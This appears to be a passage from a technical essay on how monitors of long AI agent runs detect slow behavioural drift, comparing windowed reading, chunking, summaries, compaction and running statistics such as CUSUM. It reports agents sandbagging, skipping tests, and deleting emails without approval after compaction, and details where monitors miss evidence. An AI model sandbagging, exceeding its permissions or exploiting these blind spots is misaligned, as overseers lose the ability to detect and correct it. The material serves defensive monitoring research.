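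Extraction works better for detecting sabotage than for detecting drift. The first model has to select the excerpts that matter, and when behaviour drifts slowly, no single excerpt stands out. If it selected 20 skipped test runs, the second model would still not have the total, which could be 200 or 300.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, already in use, that relies on the same effect. It decides whether Claude Code may take an action without asking the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. When the engineers restored the omitted material, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's account less influence over the verdict. Removing the user's messages as well reduced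 misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The test set held only 52 real actions, and the finished system still missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Leaving out results also removes evidence. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The monitors that Han and colleagues tested needed much the same information to approve a clean plan. What can safely be left out therefore depends on what the monitor is checking for, and the repetitive part of the log may be useful for detecting drift.

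### Reading only a window

Many monitors never receive the whole history. *StopLoss* (2026) presents a small model that predicts whether an agent's run will fail, so that the software can stop the run early. The model reads at most the last three steps. The software first cuts each action to 700 characters and each result to 900. If the input still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the software removes text from the middle.

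*UniClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a model to grade runs. When a run is large, the grader receives the beginning and end of the transcript, with a marker where the middle is missing. It may open specific parts of the full transcript if evidence seems to be missing, but it is instructed not to read them all, because that would exceed its token budget.

This arrangement makes sense for grading, since the beginning usually contains the task and the end contains the outcome. It works less well for a monitor, which can search for missing evidence only if the text it already has points to a gap. A customer complaint about a missing file might lead it back to the step that deleted the file, but a slightly lower rate of testing would not prompt it to search at all.

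We can use the 10,000-step example to calculate how much harder drift is to detect when the monitor reads only a window. The scores have a standard deviation of 1, and in a drifting run their mean rises from 0 to 0.05 after step 2,000. Averaging the scores over the whole run catches 98% of drifting runs, with false alarms in 2.3% of normal ones.

Now suppose the monitor reads 100 steps at a time, averages the scores in each window and discards them before reading the next. The standard error of a window's average is 1/√100 = 0.1, so drift of 0.05 moves the average by only half a standard error.

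The monitor also has 100 chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. At 3.5 standard errors, a normal window exceeds the threshold with probability 0.00023, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.3%.

A drifted window starts half a standard error higher, so it has to exceed its own mean by 3 standard errors, which happens with probability 0.00135. The run contains 80 drifted windows and 20 normal ones. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is

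1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁸⁰ × (1 − 0.00023)²⁰ ≈ 11%.

The monitor reads every step of the run and catches only 11% of drifting runs. If it read only the last 100 steps, it could lower its threshold to 2 standard errors, but it would catch just 7%.

Longer windows help, as the same calculation shows for other lengths. In each row, the threshold keeps false alarms at about 2.3% per run.

| Steps read together | Readings per run | Drift, in standard errors | Alarm threshold, in standard errors | Drifting runs caught |
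|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 59% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 98% |

A longer window improves detection because the random errors within it cancel more fully. The monitor also takes fewer readings, so it can use a lower threshold. Sliding a 100-step window forward one step at a time would add thousands of readings, but each would still combine only 100 steps.

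A monitor that does not know the agent's normal mean would do even worse. It might compare each window's average with that of the window before. In the example, those averages differ systematically only once, at step 2,000, because the mean stays at its new level afterward. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.14, so the monitor has one chance to notice a change of about a third of a standard error.

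A stronger model would not recover evidence that the window leaves out. Xu built a test in which monitors had to compare two runs, because a single run contained no information about the leak. When he gave them only one run, no monitor could have done better than chance, and their average scores were between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns.

### Reading in pieces

A monitor that reads one piece at a time covers the whole history and keeps a result from each piece. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* documents a common version of this method, used in software for checking agent transcripts. If a transcript is too long for the model's context window, the software divides it into segments that each fit within 80% of the window. The model answers the same question about each segment without access to the others, and the user chooses a rule for combining the answers. For a yes-or-no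 question, the combined answer can be yes if any segment produced a yes, or it can follow the majority. For numbers, the options include the highest, lowest and average. Written answers can be combined by another language model.

A monitor can do better reading a transcript in pieces than reading it whole, even when the whole transcript easily fits in its context window. A small experiment compared the two methods on 553 transcripts from MALT, a dataset that METR assembled. 293 transcripts were harmless, and in the rest the agent was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, which has a context window of a million tokens, and no transcript exceeded 150,000. It first read each transcript whole and scored it from 0 to 100 for deception. It then scored them in chunks of 20 consecutive messages, and the highest chunk score became the transcript's score.

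Chunking greatly improved detection of some kinds of sandbagging. Of the cases that whole reading had missed, it caught about 93% where the agent had solved only part of a problem, about 86% where the agent had imitated a weaker model, and about 45% where the agent had refused to do the work. It improved detection of sabotage only marginally. Whole reading did better on only one transcript. Every remaining error under chunking was a miss, so the improvement did not come from extra false alarms.

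Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about parts of the task it did not need, or any of the 17 in which it gave up with resources left. The monitor's scores were close to 0, so it was wrong with high confidence. People who reviewed the transcripts could find the behaviour in them.

One explanation is that chunking helps when the evidence sits in a short stretch, because a single chunk can separate it from thousands of distracting tokens. That fits the results, but the experiment did not measure how concentrated the evidence was. It also used one chunk size and one small model, and a stronger model might have gained less from chunking. In most of the sandbagging transcripts, the agent had been prompted to sandbag.

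Keeping the highest score makes sense when the harm comes in a burst. Suppose a monitor divides a run into 100 pieces, scores the 99 harmless ones at 5 out of 100, and scores the one where the agent steals a database at 90. The average is 5.85, which looks like an ordinary run, but the highest score is 90, which would be hard to miss.

For slow drift the advantage reverses. If the pieces are the 100-step windows from the example and each piece's score is its average, drift raises the highest of the 100 scores by roughly 0.4 standard errors, about as much as the highest score varies by chance between normal runs. A monitor that uses only the highest score discards the other 99, which contain most of the evidence. The calculation is the same as before, so this monitor catches 11% of drifting runs. If it reads the same pieces but averages their scores, the result is exactly the average of the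 whole run, and it catches 98%.

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor the written reasoning of other models. They split long reasoning into overlapping windows, repeat the task and the monitoring question with each one, and average the two highest scores instead of using only the highest. The overlap helps keep evidence from being split between windows, and averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd window. The method can still miss weak evidence spread across many windows, because a small increase in every score would raise the top two only slightly.

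Averaging works only if the scores for individual pieces are informative. In the chunking experiment, the monitor gave mostly extreme scores, near 0 or 100, as METR's monitors had done on the same dataset. If a monitor gives 0 to every mildly unusual piece, averaging can't recover evidence that is spread across many of them.

Even yes-or-no answers can preserve much of the signal if the question is well chosen. Suppose the monitor checks whether each 100-step piece has an average score above the normal mean. About 50 of the 100 pieces would be above it by chance in a normal run, compared with about 65 in a drifting run. Raising an alarm at 61 or more would flag 1.8% of normal runs and about 85% of drifting ones. If the monitor instead checked each piece for a serious violation, it would probably find none in either kind of run, and no rule for combining the answers could then tell the runs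 apart.

Scoring each piece numerically does not help when the evidence is split between pieces. If the three supplier payments that together break the spending limit fall in different pieces, each piece looks harmless, and averaging the scores does not reveal the violation. A piece can also lack the context needed to judge it. If a user gives permission in the third piece and the agent relies on it in the fortieth, a monitor reading only the fortieth may raise a false alarm. Yan and colleagues repeat the original task with every piece, which gives the monitor the goal but not the permissions and totals that accumulate during the run.

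### Whether larger context windows will solve the problem

As context windows grow, monitors may have less need to cut histories. At 500 tokens per step, a million-token window holds 2,000 steps, and a monitor that could average scores perfectly over that length would catch 83% of drifting runs in the example. A 5-million-token window would hold the entire run. Models are also getting better at using long inputs. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was much less affected by the weakness in the middle than a model that answered immediately, and later models may do better still.

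But a larger context window gives a monitor access to more evidence without making it better at combining that evidence. The failures described above happened with transcripts that fit in the window. Martin and Roger tested models that accept about a million tokens. In the chunking experiment, the longest transcripts filled only about 15% of the monitor's window, and the same model had found planted facts with perfect recall in OpenAI's tests over the full million tokens.

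The amount of text required also rises quickly as drift gets weaker. If drift of size *δ* is present from the first step, the average of *n* steps lies *δ*√*n* standard errors above normal. Reaching 4 standard errors therefore takes

*n* = (4/*δ*)² steps.

At 500 tokens per step, the 6,400 steps needed to detect drift of 0.05 come to 3.2 million tokens. Detecting drift of 0.025 takes 25,600 steps, or 12.8 million tokens. Each time the drift halves, the monitor needs a window four times as long to detect it with the same confidence.

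## What summaries keep and what they drop

A monitor that can't read a whole history well can read a summary instead. A model reads all of the text once and writes a shorter version, so no step has to go unread. But the model and its instructions determine which details the summary keeps, so the summary may miss slow drift, whose details each look unimportant on their own.

### How a monitor builds a summary

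In February 2025, Anthropic published a method of this kind for finding customers who misused a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes two rounds of summarising. First, a language model reads a single interaction (one prompt and the response to it), which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model condenses this to a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing and analyses possible harms.

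The instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier to what it has read. Anthropic uses these labels to choose which reports people review. Each usage summary cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can check the originals.

The same method could work on one long run, with segments in place of interactions. If a monitor split a history of 4.8 million tokens into segments of 50,000 tokens and summarised each in 300 tokens, the second-round model would read 97 summaries totalling about 29,000 tokens, or 0.6% of the original.

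Some monitors summarise every step. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks the actions of an agent operating a computer. After each action, a model writes a short description of the action and the visible changes, and the guardrail reads these descriptions instead of old screenshots. Writing them doesn't delay the check because the model does it while the agent works. The list of descriptions still grows with the run, but more slowly than the full record.

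Summaries can reveal harms that no single interaction shows, which is the best argument for using them. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately can't distinguish the two, but a model that reads summaries of hundreds of such requests from one user can. Summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Sumers and colleagues told their model to also flag overtly harmful uses that its instructions didn't describe, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

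Monitoring through summaries catches a click farm more easily than slow drift. Each interaction summary can record that the user asked for a click, so that evidence reaches the second round of summarizing. The evidence of drift may be a small change in how often something happens, which the first round can easily obscure.

### What the human ratings measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of interactions with the originals and graded the summaries on a four-point scale. They found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Both figures include summaries graded "Mostly", the second-highest grade, which allowed minor deficiencies.

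These ratings apply to one summary at a time, so they don't measure whether a trend across many summaries survives. When the coding agent's rate of skipped tests rises from 10% to 15%, a segment with 20 edits goes from two skipped test runs on average to three. "The agent usually ran the tests" accurately describes both. A rater could reasonably pass every summary in the run, and the second-round model would then read the same sentence 100 times with no sign of a change.

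Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of usage summaries is harder to measure. Reviewers read the summary first. If they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. In their experience the summaries were highly reliable. But a reviewer who starts from the summary will have trouble noticing a pattern that it omits.

### Why summarising can only lose evidence

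A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on every summary. Let *D* be whether the agent has drifted, *H* its history and *S* a summary written from that history. The mutual information *I*(*D*; *H*) measures, in bits, how much the history reduces uncertainty about whether the agent has drifted. The inequality is

*I*(*D*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *H*).

A summary can't hold more information about drift than the history does, because the summary is made only from the history. If two histories lead to the same summary, nobody can tell them apart from the summary alone. The summary holds as much information about drift as the history only if it is a sufficient statistic for *D*, meaning it keeps everything the history reveals about whether the agent has drifted.

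The inequality also applies to each further round of summarising. If a model writes a second summary, *S*₂, from the first one alone, then *I*(*D*; *S*₂) ≤ *I*(*D*; *S*). The second summary may be better organised, but it can't recover the fact that a test run was skipped if the first one left that out.

This argument doesn't establish how much evidence a summary loses, which can be anything from none to all of it. It also covers only the information in a text, and a monitor may be unable to use all of that information. A model that reads 5 million tokens badly may judge drift less accurately than one that reads a good page of notes, even though the notes contain less evidence.

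### The loss depends on what the summary records

The 10,000-step example shows how much it matters what a summary keeps. Each step's score has a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises the mean from 0 to 0.05 after step 2,000. Suppose a summariser condenses only the 8,000 drifting steps, and the reader compares the summary with what 8,000 normal steps would produce.

If the summary records the total of all the scores, drift raises the expected total from 0 to 8,000 × 0.05 = 400. The total has a standard deviation of √8,000 ≈ 89, so drift shifts it by 400/89 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations. This is slightly more than the 4.0 for the whole run, which includes 2,000 normal steps that add noise but no drift.

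If the summary records only how many steps scored above 2, the expected count is 205 with drift and 182 without. The standard deviation is about 13.3, so the difference is about 1.7 standard deviations. If the summary lists only the exceptional steps, those that scored above 4, the list will be empty for about 78% of normal runs and 73% of drifting ones.

| What the summary records | Expected in 8,000 normal steps | Expected in 8,000 drifting steps | Difference, in standard deviations |
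|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all scores | 0 | 400 | 4.5 |
| Number of steps above 0 | 4,000 | 4,160 | 3.6 |
| Number of steps above 1 | 1,269 | 1,368 | 3.0 |
| Number of steps above 2 | 182 | 205 | 1.7 |
| Number of steps above 3 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Steps above 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.1 |

Counting the steps that score above the normal mean keeps about 80% of the signal, even though it reduces each score to a yes or no. A summariser instructed to report notable events produces something closer to the bottom row.

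A summariser told what to count can therefore keep much of the signal. "The agent made 20 edits and skipped the tests after 3 of them" is only a little longer than "The agent usually ran the tests", and a second-round model can add up the counts. Over 2,000 edits, the drifting agent's total would differ from a normal agent's by more than 7 standard deviations.

But somebody has to decide in advance what to count, and this weakens one of the main arguments for summarising, which is that a summary can include harms nobody listed. That works for a striking harm, such as buying ingredients for explosives, but a slow change is easier to miss. If the instructions don't mention testing, a summariser has little reason to record that the agent skipped three test runs in a segment rather than two.

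Small choices of wording can determine which changes a summary keeps. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has specified in advance, has a model describe each action in about ten words and its likely motive in about ten more. The model is instructed to use generic phrases such as "run the test suite", so that the same action in two different codebases gets nearly the same description. It is also instructed to report failures but leave out the content of successful output. These descriptions make actions easy to count, so a monitor could use them to detect a falling rate of testing. But the monitor would probably miss the three payments that together break a spending limit, because generic wording drops the amounts.

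A monitor can also shorten a record without a summariser. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested observation masking, which replaces old tool results with a placeholder and keeps the agent's actions. Coding agents solved about as many problems with masking as with written summaries. The paper did not test monitors. A monitor reading a masked record could still count how often the agent ran the tests, but not how often the tests passed.

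### How long a summary has to be

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studies how long a summary must be to answer questions asked only after it is written. In the paper's model, a condenser turns the history into a message of at most *B* bits. An interpreter then receives a question from a known set and answers it using only the message.

Their main theorem links this to a standard problem in computer science. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message without knowing the question. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with at most a given error rate. By the theorem, the smallest workable *B* equals this complexity. The proof is that the condenser has the same job as Alice and the interpreter has the same job as Bob, so any method that solves one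 problem solves the other with the same message length and errors. Researchers have already worked out the complexity of many kinds of question, and all of those results apply to summaries.

How long a summary must be depends heavily on what the monitor may need to find out from it. If the monitor needs only the number of times the agent skipped the tests in 2,000 edits, 11 bits are enough, because the count is a whole number from 0 to 2,000. Counts for 100 different behaviours would fit in 1,100 bits. But if the monitor may need to find out whether the agent ran the tests after any particular edit, and the answer must always be right, the summary needs one bit per edit in the worst case, or 2,000 bits for this behaviour alone. A very short summary can therefore preserve evidence of slow drift as long as the questions are fixed in advance.

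Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that copying selected items can take more space than writing something new. In their example, a message must record which of *n* possible items the agent has seen. A newly written message can mark each item as present or absent, using *n* bits. A message made of copied items may need *n* log₂ *n* bits, which for 1,024 items is 10,240 bits instead of 1,024. Extracts, which also copy selected items, have a similar disadvantage when the evidence is a total.

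The theorem shows how long the best possible summary must be, but a language model's summary may be much worse. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. According to the instructions, all later questions would be about whether a given address was on the list. In three runs, the model then answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of questions wrongly. Guessing would get 50% wrong. With the full list in context, the model got 2% wrong.

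The summaries averaged about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, so no method could have done very well at that length. But a Bloom filter, a compact data structure built for such questions, would have been wrong only about a third of the time. The model instead described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing pages, well-known sites and Canadian topics. This was one service on one task, and a long list of addresses is much harder to compress than a count. Still, it shows that a summariser told exactly what it will be asked can fail to store the answer in a usable form.

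### Which instructions vanish when agents compact their context

Most measurements of what summaries drop come from compaction, so they apply to monitors only by analogy. An agent's summary is meant to let the work continue, while a monitor's is meant to reveal problems. The measurements also cover lost instructions rather than drift. In the sessions Ding and colleagues collected, drift survived compaction almost unchanged. The measurements are still relevant because a monitor's summary also needs to include the user's instructions.

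In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so lost instructions were not the only cause.

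They then inserted instructions of this kind into histories of about 100,000 tokens and tested several ways of compacting them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of history and the prompt. Instructions about how the agent should reach its answer survived least often with every method. Length also affected survival. On one set of agent histories, about 90% of the instructions survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

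*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much lower losses in real coding sessions. Of the 269 user instructions identified in 44 sessions, 81% were still present after the next compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can rediscover what it is building from its files, but a ban on touching a folder may exist only in the conversation.

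The gap between 17% and 81% probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues placed each instruction once, at the start of a long history, and some of those histories joined separate conversations together. They also tested mostly smaller, open-weight models. But they also found heavy losses in unaltered coding histories, where no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 naturally occurring instructions. Neither overall rate reliably predicts how a monitor's summariser would perform. Both studies found that summaries are especially likely to lose instructions about how to work, which include the testing rules and scope limits that a monitor needs to recognise drift.

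### What repeated summarising does

Losses can build up when each summary replaces the last. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. The model had instructions to keep constraints in the summary, but once a rule was gone, the agent could not recover it from its context.

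Part of that rise may come from the mix of models. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may account for more of the later summaries.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, found a steeper fall. They took the instruction files of 20 real agent projects and compacted them repeatedly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to keep every safety rule word for word. The files retained 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. The test was severe because the researchers cut off any text beyond the length limit before scoring it, and if each round halved the file, only 3% of its original length remained after the fifth.

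How many rounds of summarising a detail goes through depends on how the summaries are arranged. If a monitor keeps one running summary and rewrites it after every segment, a detail from the first segment has to survive every later rewrite. With Anthropic's two-round method, each detail passes through only two summaries, however long the run is. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail would survive two rounds 81% of the time and 20 rounds 12% of the time. *CliffCompaction* (2026) also avoids resummarising old summaries, by compressing only the newest stretch of an agent's work each time, but it discards the previous summary, so older details survive only if they reappear in the later work. A monitor could keep all of its segment summaries, but the second-round report would then have to cover more of them as the run got longer.

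### Keeping the rules separate

The most effective remedy in these studies was to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message, extract any lasting instruction and add it to a list. The software then attached the list to the ordinary summary. This kept between 90% and 95% of instructions in the three test settings, where the summaries alone had kept an average of 1% to 12%. Agents' compliance, measured with two-option questions, rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the ordinary summariser to pay special attention to instructions helped less, keeping under 40% in the chat setting, compared with 90% for the separate list.

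Zerhoudi and colleagues sort each line of an agent's instructions and notes by type. Their software keeps rules and procedures word for word and compresses background facts, preferences and past events. After five rounds, 96% of the rules survived, partly because the same labels determined which lines the software protected and which the researchers counted as rules. Recognising a rule is harder than preserving it. When a rule took the form of a plain fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", a standard prompt identified it only 62% of the time. A prompt that asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%.

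Extraction works well for rules because a rule usually appears in full in one place. A monitor could use extraction to keep the user's instructions and approvals, but would still need another way to detect slow drift.

### Direct tests on monitors

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested whether a monitor can work from a summary alone. One model wrote a factual account of each finished run, called a ledger, without knowing which policies the monitor would later check. A second model then received the ledger and one policy, and judged whether the agent had broken that policy. The term comes from the ledger-based monitoring that Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Paranoid Monitors*.

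The best accounts were plain chronological prose with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues compared a monitor reading short accounts with the same 12-billion-parameter model reading the full runs. They scored each by the chance that it would rate a run that broke the policy as more suspicious than one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The monitor reading short accounts did significantly better on four of eight sets of policies, with no significant difference on the other four. On a set of policies that required combining several facts, it scored 0.777, compared with 0.706 for the same model and 0.713 for a larger one, both reading the full runs. Most of that gain came from one policy, which prohibited emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

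The accounts held less information than the full records, consistent with the data-processing inequality, but a small model could use more of it. Using the accounts for eight separate policy checks took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the run each time, although using them for a single check took slightly more.

The accounts worked badly when the writer had cut the material containing the evidence. When agents operated a computer, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and the monitor scored 0.770 with the account, compared with 0.896 with the full record. The monitor also did worse with the account on policies that depended on what a message said.

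The result most relevant to drift concerns policies that required counting changed orders or adding up payments across a run. In one set of customer-service runs, the larger model with the full record beat the smaller one with the account by 0.080. Some of that lead may be due to the larger model's size. But a summary can lose a total, and in one case an account in a more structured format combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount. The runs were also short, with half of those in the main benchmark under 28,000 tokens, so the study can't show how well such accounts would work for histories too long for any monitor to read in full.

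*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether summaries preserve a trend. The researchers studied how a model's behaviour changed over 25 batches of training on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. A summarizing model condensed each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the 36 game summaries from each batch into one. The batch summaries kept their batch numbers, so their order remained visible. Claude Opus 4.5 read them and proposed 14 ways the trained model's behaviour had changed.

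To test each proposal, the researchers showed AI judges two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. Only 3 of the 14 proposals from summaries (21%) made the judges significantly more accurate. A second method looked for patterns in the activations of a separate model as it read the games, and 26 of its 29 proposals (90%) passed the same test. Yet three experts had rated the proposals from summaries as slightly more helpful, at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for those from the second method.

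Many of the proposals from the summaries concerned strategy, such as offering a pact while planning to attack the same player, and 250-token excerpts may be too short to show that. The poor result doesn't prove that those proposals were wrong. But the summaries largely missed several habits that the other method found, including a growing tendency to write in the persona of an emperor. The instructions for the summaries emphasised diplomatic exchanges, strategic decisions and anomalous behaviour, and didn't include tracking how often such a habit appeared.

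## How a few running numbers can preserve a slow signal

A short summary can keep the evidence of slow drift if it records the right totals, but a monitor can also keep these totals without writing a summary. It scores each step as it arrives, updates a few stored numbers and discards the step. These numbers are called running statistics. Each has a fixed size, and the monitor can update it without rereading earlier steps. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one function scores each interaction, another combines the scores so far, and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined score passes a threshold.

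### Two numbers that hold all the evidence

In the 10,000-step example, the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises their mean from 0 to 0.05 after step 2,000. Suppose for now that the monitor knows which stretch of *n* steps to examine and only has to decide whether the agent drifted by *δ* throughout that stretch or not at all.

The evidence in a score *x* is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the agent has drifted than if it has not:

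exp(−(*x* − *δ*)²/2) / exp(−*x*²/2) = exp(*δx* − *δ*²/2).

Multiplying the ratios for all *n* scores gives

exp(*δT* − *nδ*²/2),

where *T* is the total of the scores. The individual scores have dropped out. Two stretches with the same length and the same total give exactly the same evidence, whatever order the scores came in. The count and the total are therefore a sufficient statistic, and here they replace 8,000 scores with no loss. If those scores total 400, the exponent is 0.05 × 400 − 8,000 × 0.00125 = 10, and the evidence favours drift by a factor of about 22,000.

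The same holds for the coding agent that skips tests. If its chance of skipping is constant, the monitor can estimate that chance as well from the number of edits and the number of skipped tests as from the full record.

A statistic is sufficient only for a particular question under a particular model. If drift made the scores more variable without changing their mean, the total would contain almost no information about it, and the monitor would also need the sum of the squared scores. Even for a small shift in the mean, the total keeps only about half of the information if the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution.

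### Averages that remember and averages that forget

The step at which drift began is rarely known, so the total for the whole run doesn't hold all the evidence. A total of 400 could come from 10,000 slightly raised scores or from 2,000 normal scores followed by 8,000 higher ones. To keep the evidence for every possible starting point, the monitor would have to store the total at every step, which amounts to storing all the scores.

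The simplest compromise is the running mean,

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*t*−1) + (*x*(*t*) − *m*(*t*−1))/*t*.

The running mean gives every step equal weight, so it works best when drift begins early. In the example, it ends the run 4 standard errors above normal. But a long normal period dilutes later drift. If the agent drifts only in the last 8,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, the running mean ends 1.3 standard errors above normal, while the mean of those 8,000 steps alone would be 4.5 above.

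An exponentially weighted average avoids this by gradually forgetting old steps:

*A*(*t*) = (1 − *w*)·*A*(*t*−1) + *w*·*x*(*t*).

In an exponentially weighted average, the newest score has weight *w*, the one before it has weight *w*(1 − *w*), and so on. After many steps, the average has a standard deviation of √(*w*/(2 − *w*)), so a lasting shift of *δ* in the scores moves it by *δ*·√((2 − *w*)/*w*) of its standard deviations. With a weight of 0.5, the average is about as precise as a plain mean of three scores, and a shift of 0.05 moves it by only 0.09 standard deviations. With a weight of 0.001, the same shift moves it by 2.2 standard deviations.

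| Weight on the newest score | Steps until a score's weight halves | Signal 2,000 steps after onset, in standard deviations | Signal at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Running mean | never | 1.6 | 4.0 |

A very small weight eventually gives the strongest signal but responds slowly, while a larger one responds quickly to big changes and hardly at all to small ones. A monitor can keep several averages with different weights, since each takes only one stored number. But more averages mean more chances of a false alarm, so the thresholds must be higher.

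### CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that handles the unknown starting point more directly. It is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and its rule is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*), starting from *S*(0) = 0.

The monitor adds each new score to a running sum, subtracts a fixed allowance *k*, and resets the sum to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. For example, with *k* = 0.025 and a sum of 3, a score of 0.4 raises the sum to 3.375. A score of −1.2 then lowers it to 2.15. A further score of −2.5 would take it to −0.375, so the monitor resets it to zero.

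The resets let a single number cover every starting point. At any step, *S*(*t*) equals the largest total of *x* − *k* over all stretches ending at that step, or zero if every such total is negative. If *k* is half the expected shift, *δ*·*S*(*t*) is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the starting point that best fits the scores. The monitor discards the evidence about all other starting points, which it does not need to decide whether to raise an alarm.

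In the example, *k* is 0.025. The sum tends to fall by 0.025 per step while the agent behaves normally, so it keeps returning to zero, and tends to rise by 0.025 per step once the agent drifts. Siegmund's approximation estimates the average number of steps before an alarm:

(exp(−2*Δb*) + 2*Δb* − 1) / (2*Δ*²).

Here *Δ* is the mean score minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. The added 1.166 corrects for the sum usually jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. With *h* = 125 and normal behaviour, *Δ* is −0.025 and the formula gives about 433,000 steps between false alarms, or a false-alarm rate of about 2.3% per 10,000 steps. The rate is slightly lower for a new run, about 1.7%, because the sum starts at zero and takes time to build up.

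With drift of 0.05, *Δ* is +0.025 and the average delay is about 4,250 steps. This assumes the sum is at zero when drift begins. If the sum is already above zero, the delay is a few hundred steps shorter. About 94% of drifting runs produce an alarm before step 10,000. Averaging the whole run detects 98% of them, but only at the end, while reading separate 1,000-step windows detects 59%.

When a shift's size is known, no rule with the same average time between false alarms as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting it. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper about when agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, cites proofs of this from 1971 and 1986.

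CUSUM also estimates when drift began, which it takes to be the step after the last reset before the alarm. The monitor needs to store only the position of that reset, and an investigator can start reading the log there instead of at step 1. The estimate is rough for small shifts, with an average error of about 3/*δ*² steps even with the right *k*. That is 1,200 steps for a shift of 0.05 and 12 steps for a shift of 0.5.

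Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, applied CUSUM to single prompts. Some attacks append text that a program has optimised to make a chatbot drop its refusals. They measured how uncertain the chatbot was about each next token and ran CUSUM on those measurements. With Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the added text, compared with 17% to 46% for methods that scored windows of tokens. The texts were short and the change was abrupt, so the experiment is evidence that CUSUM can locate an abrupt change, but it did not test slow drift in a long run.

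### Testing after every step

A monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every step has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In the example, an alarm set at 2 standard errors goes off in 2.3% of normal runs if the monitor checks the running mean once, at the end. If it checks after every step, the alarm goes off in more than a third of normal runs.

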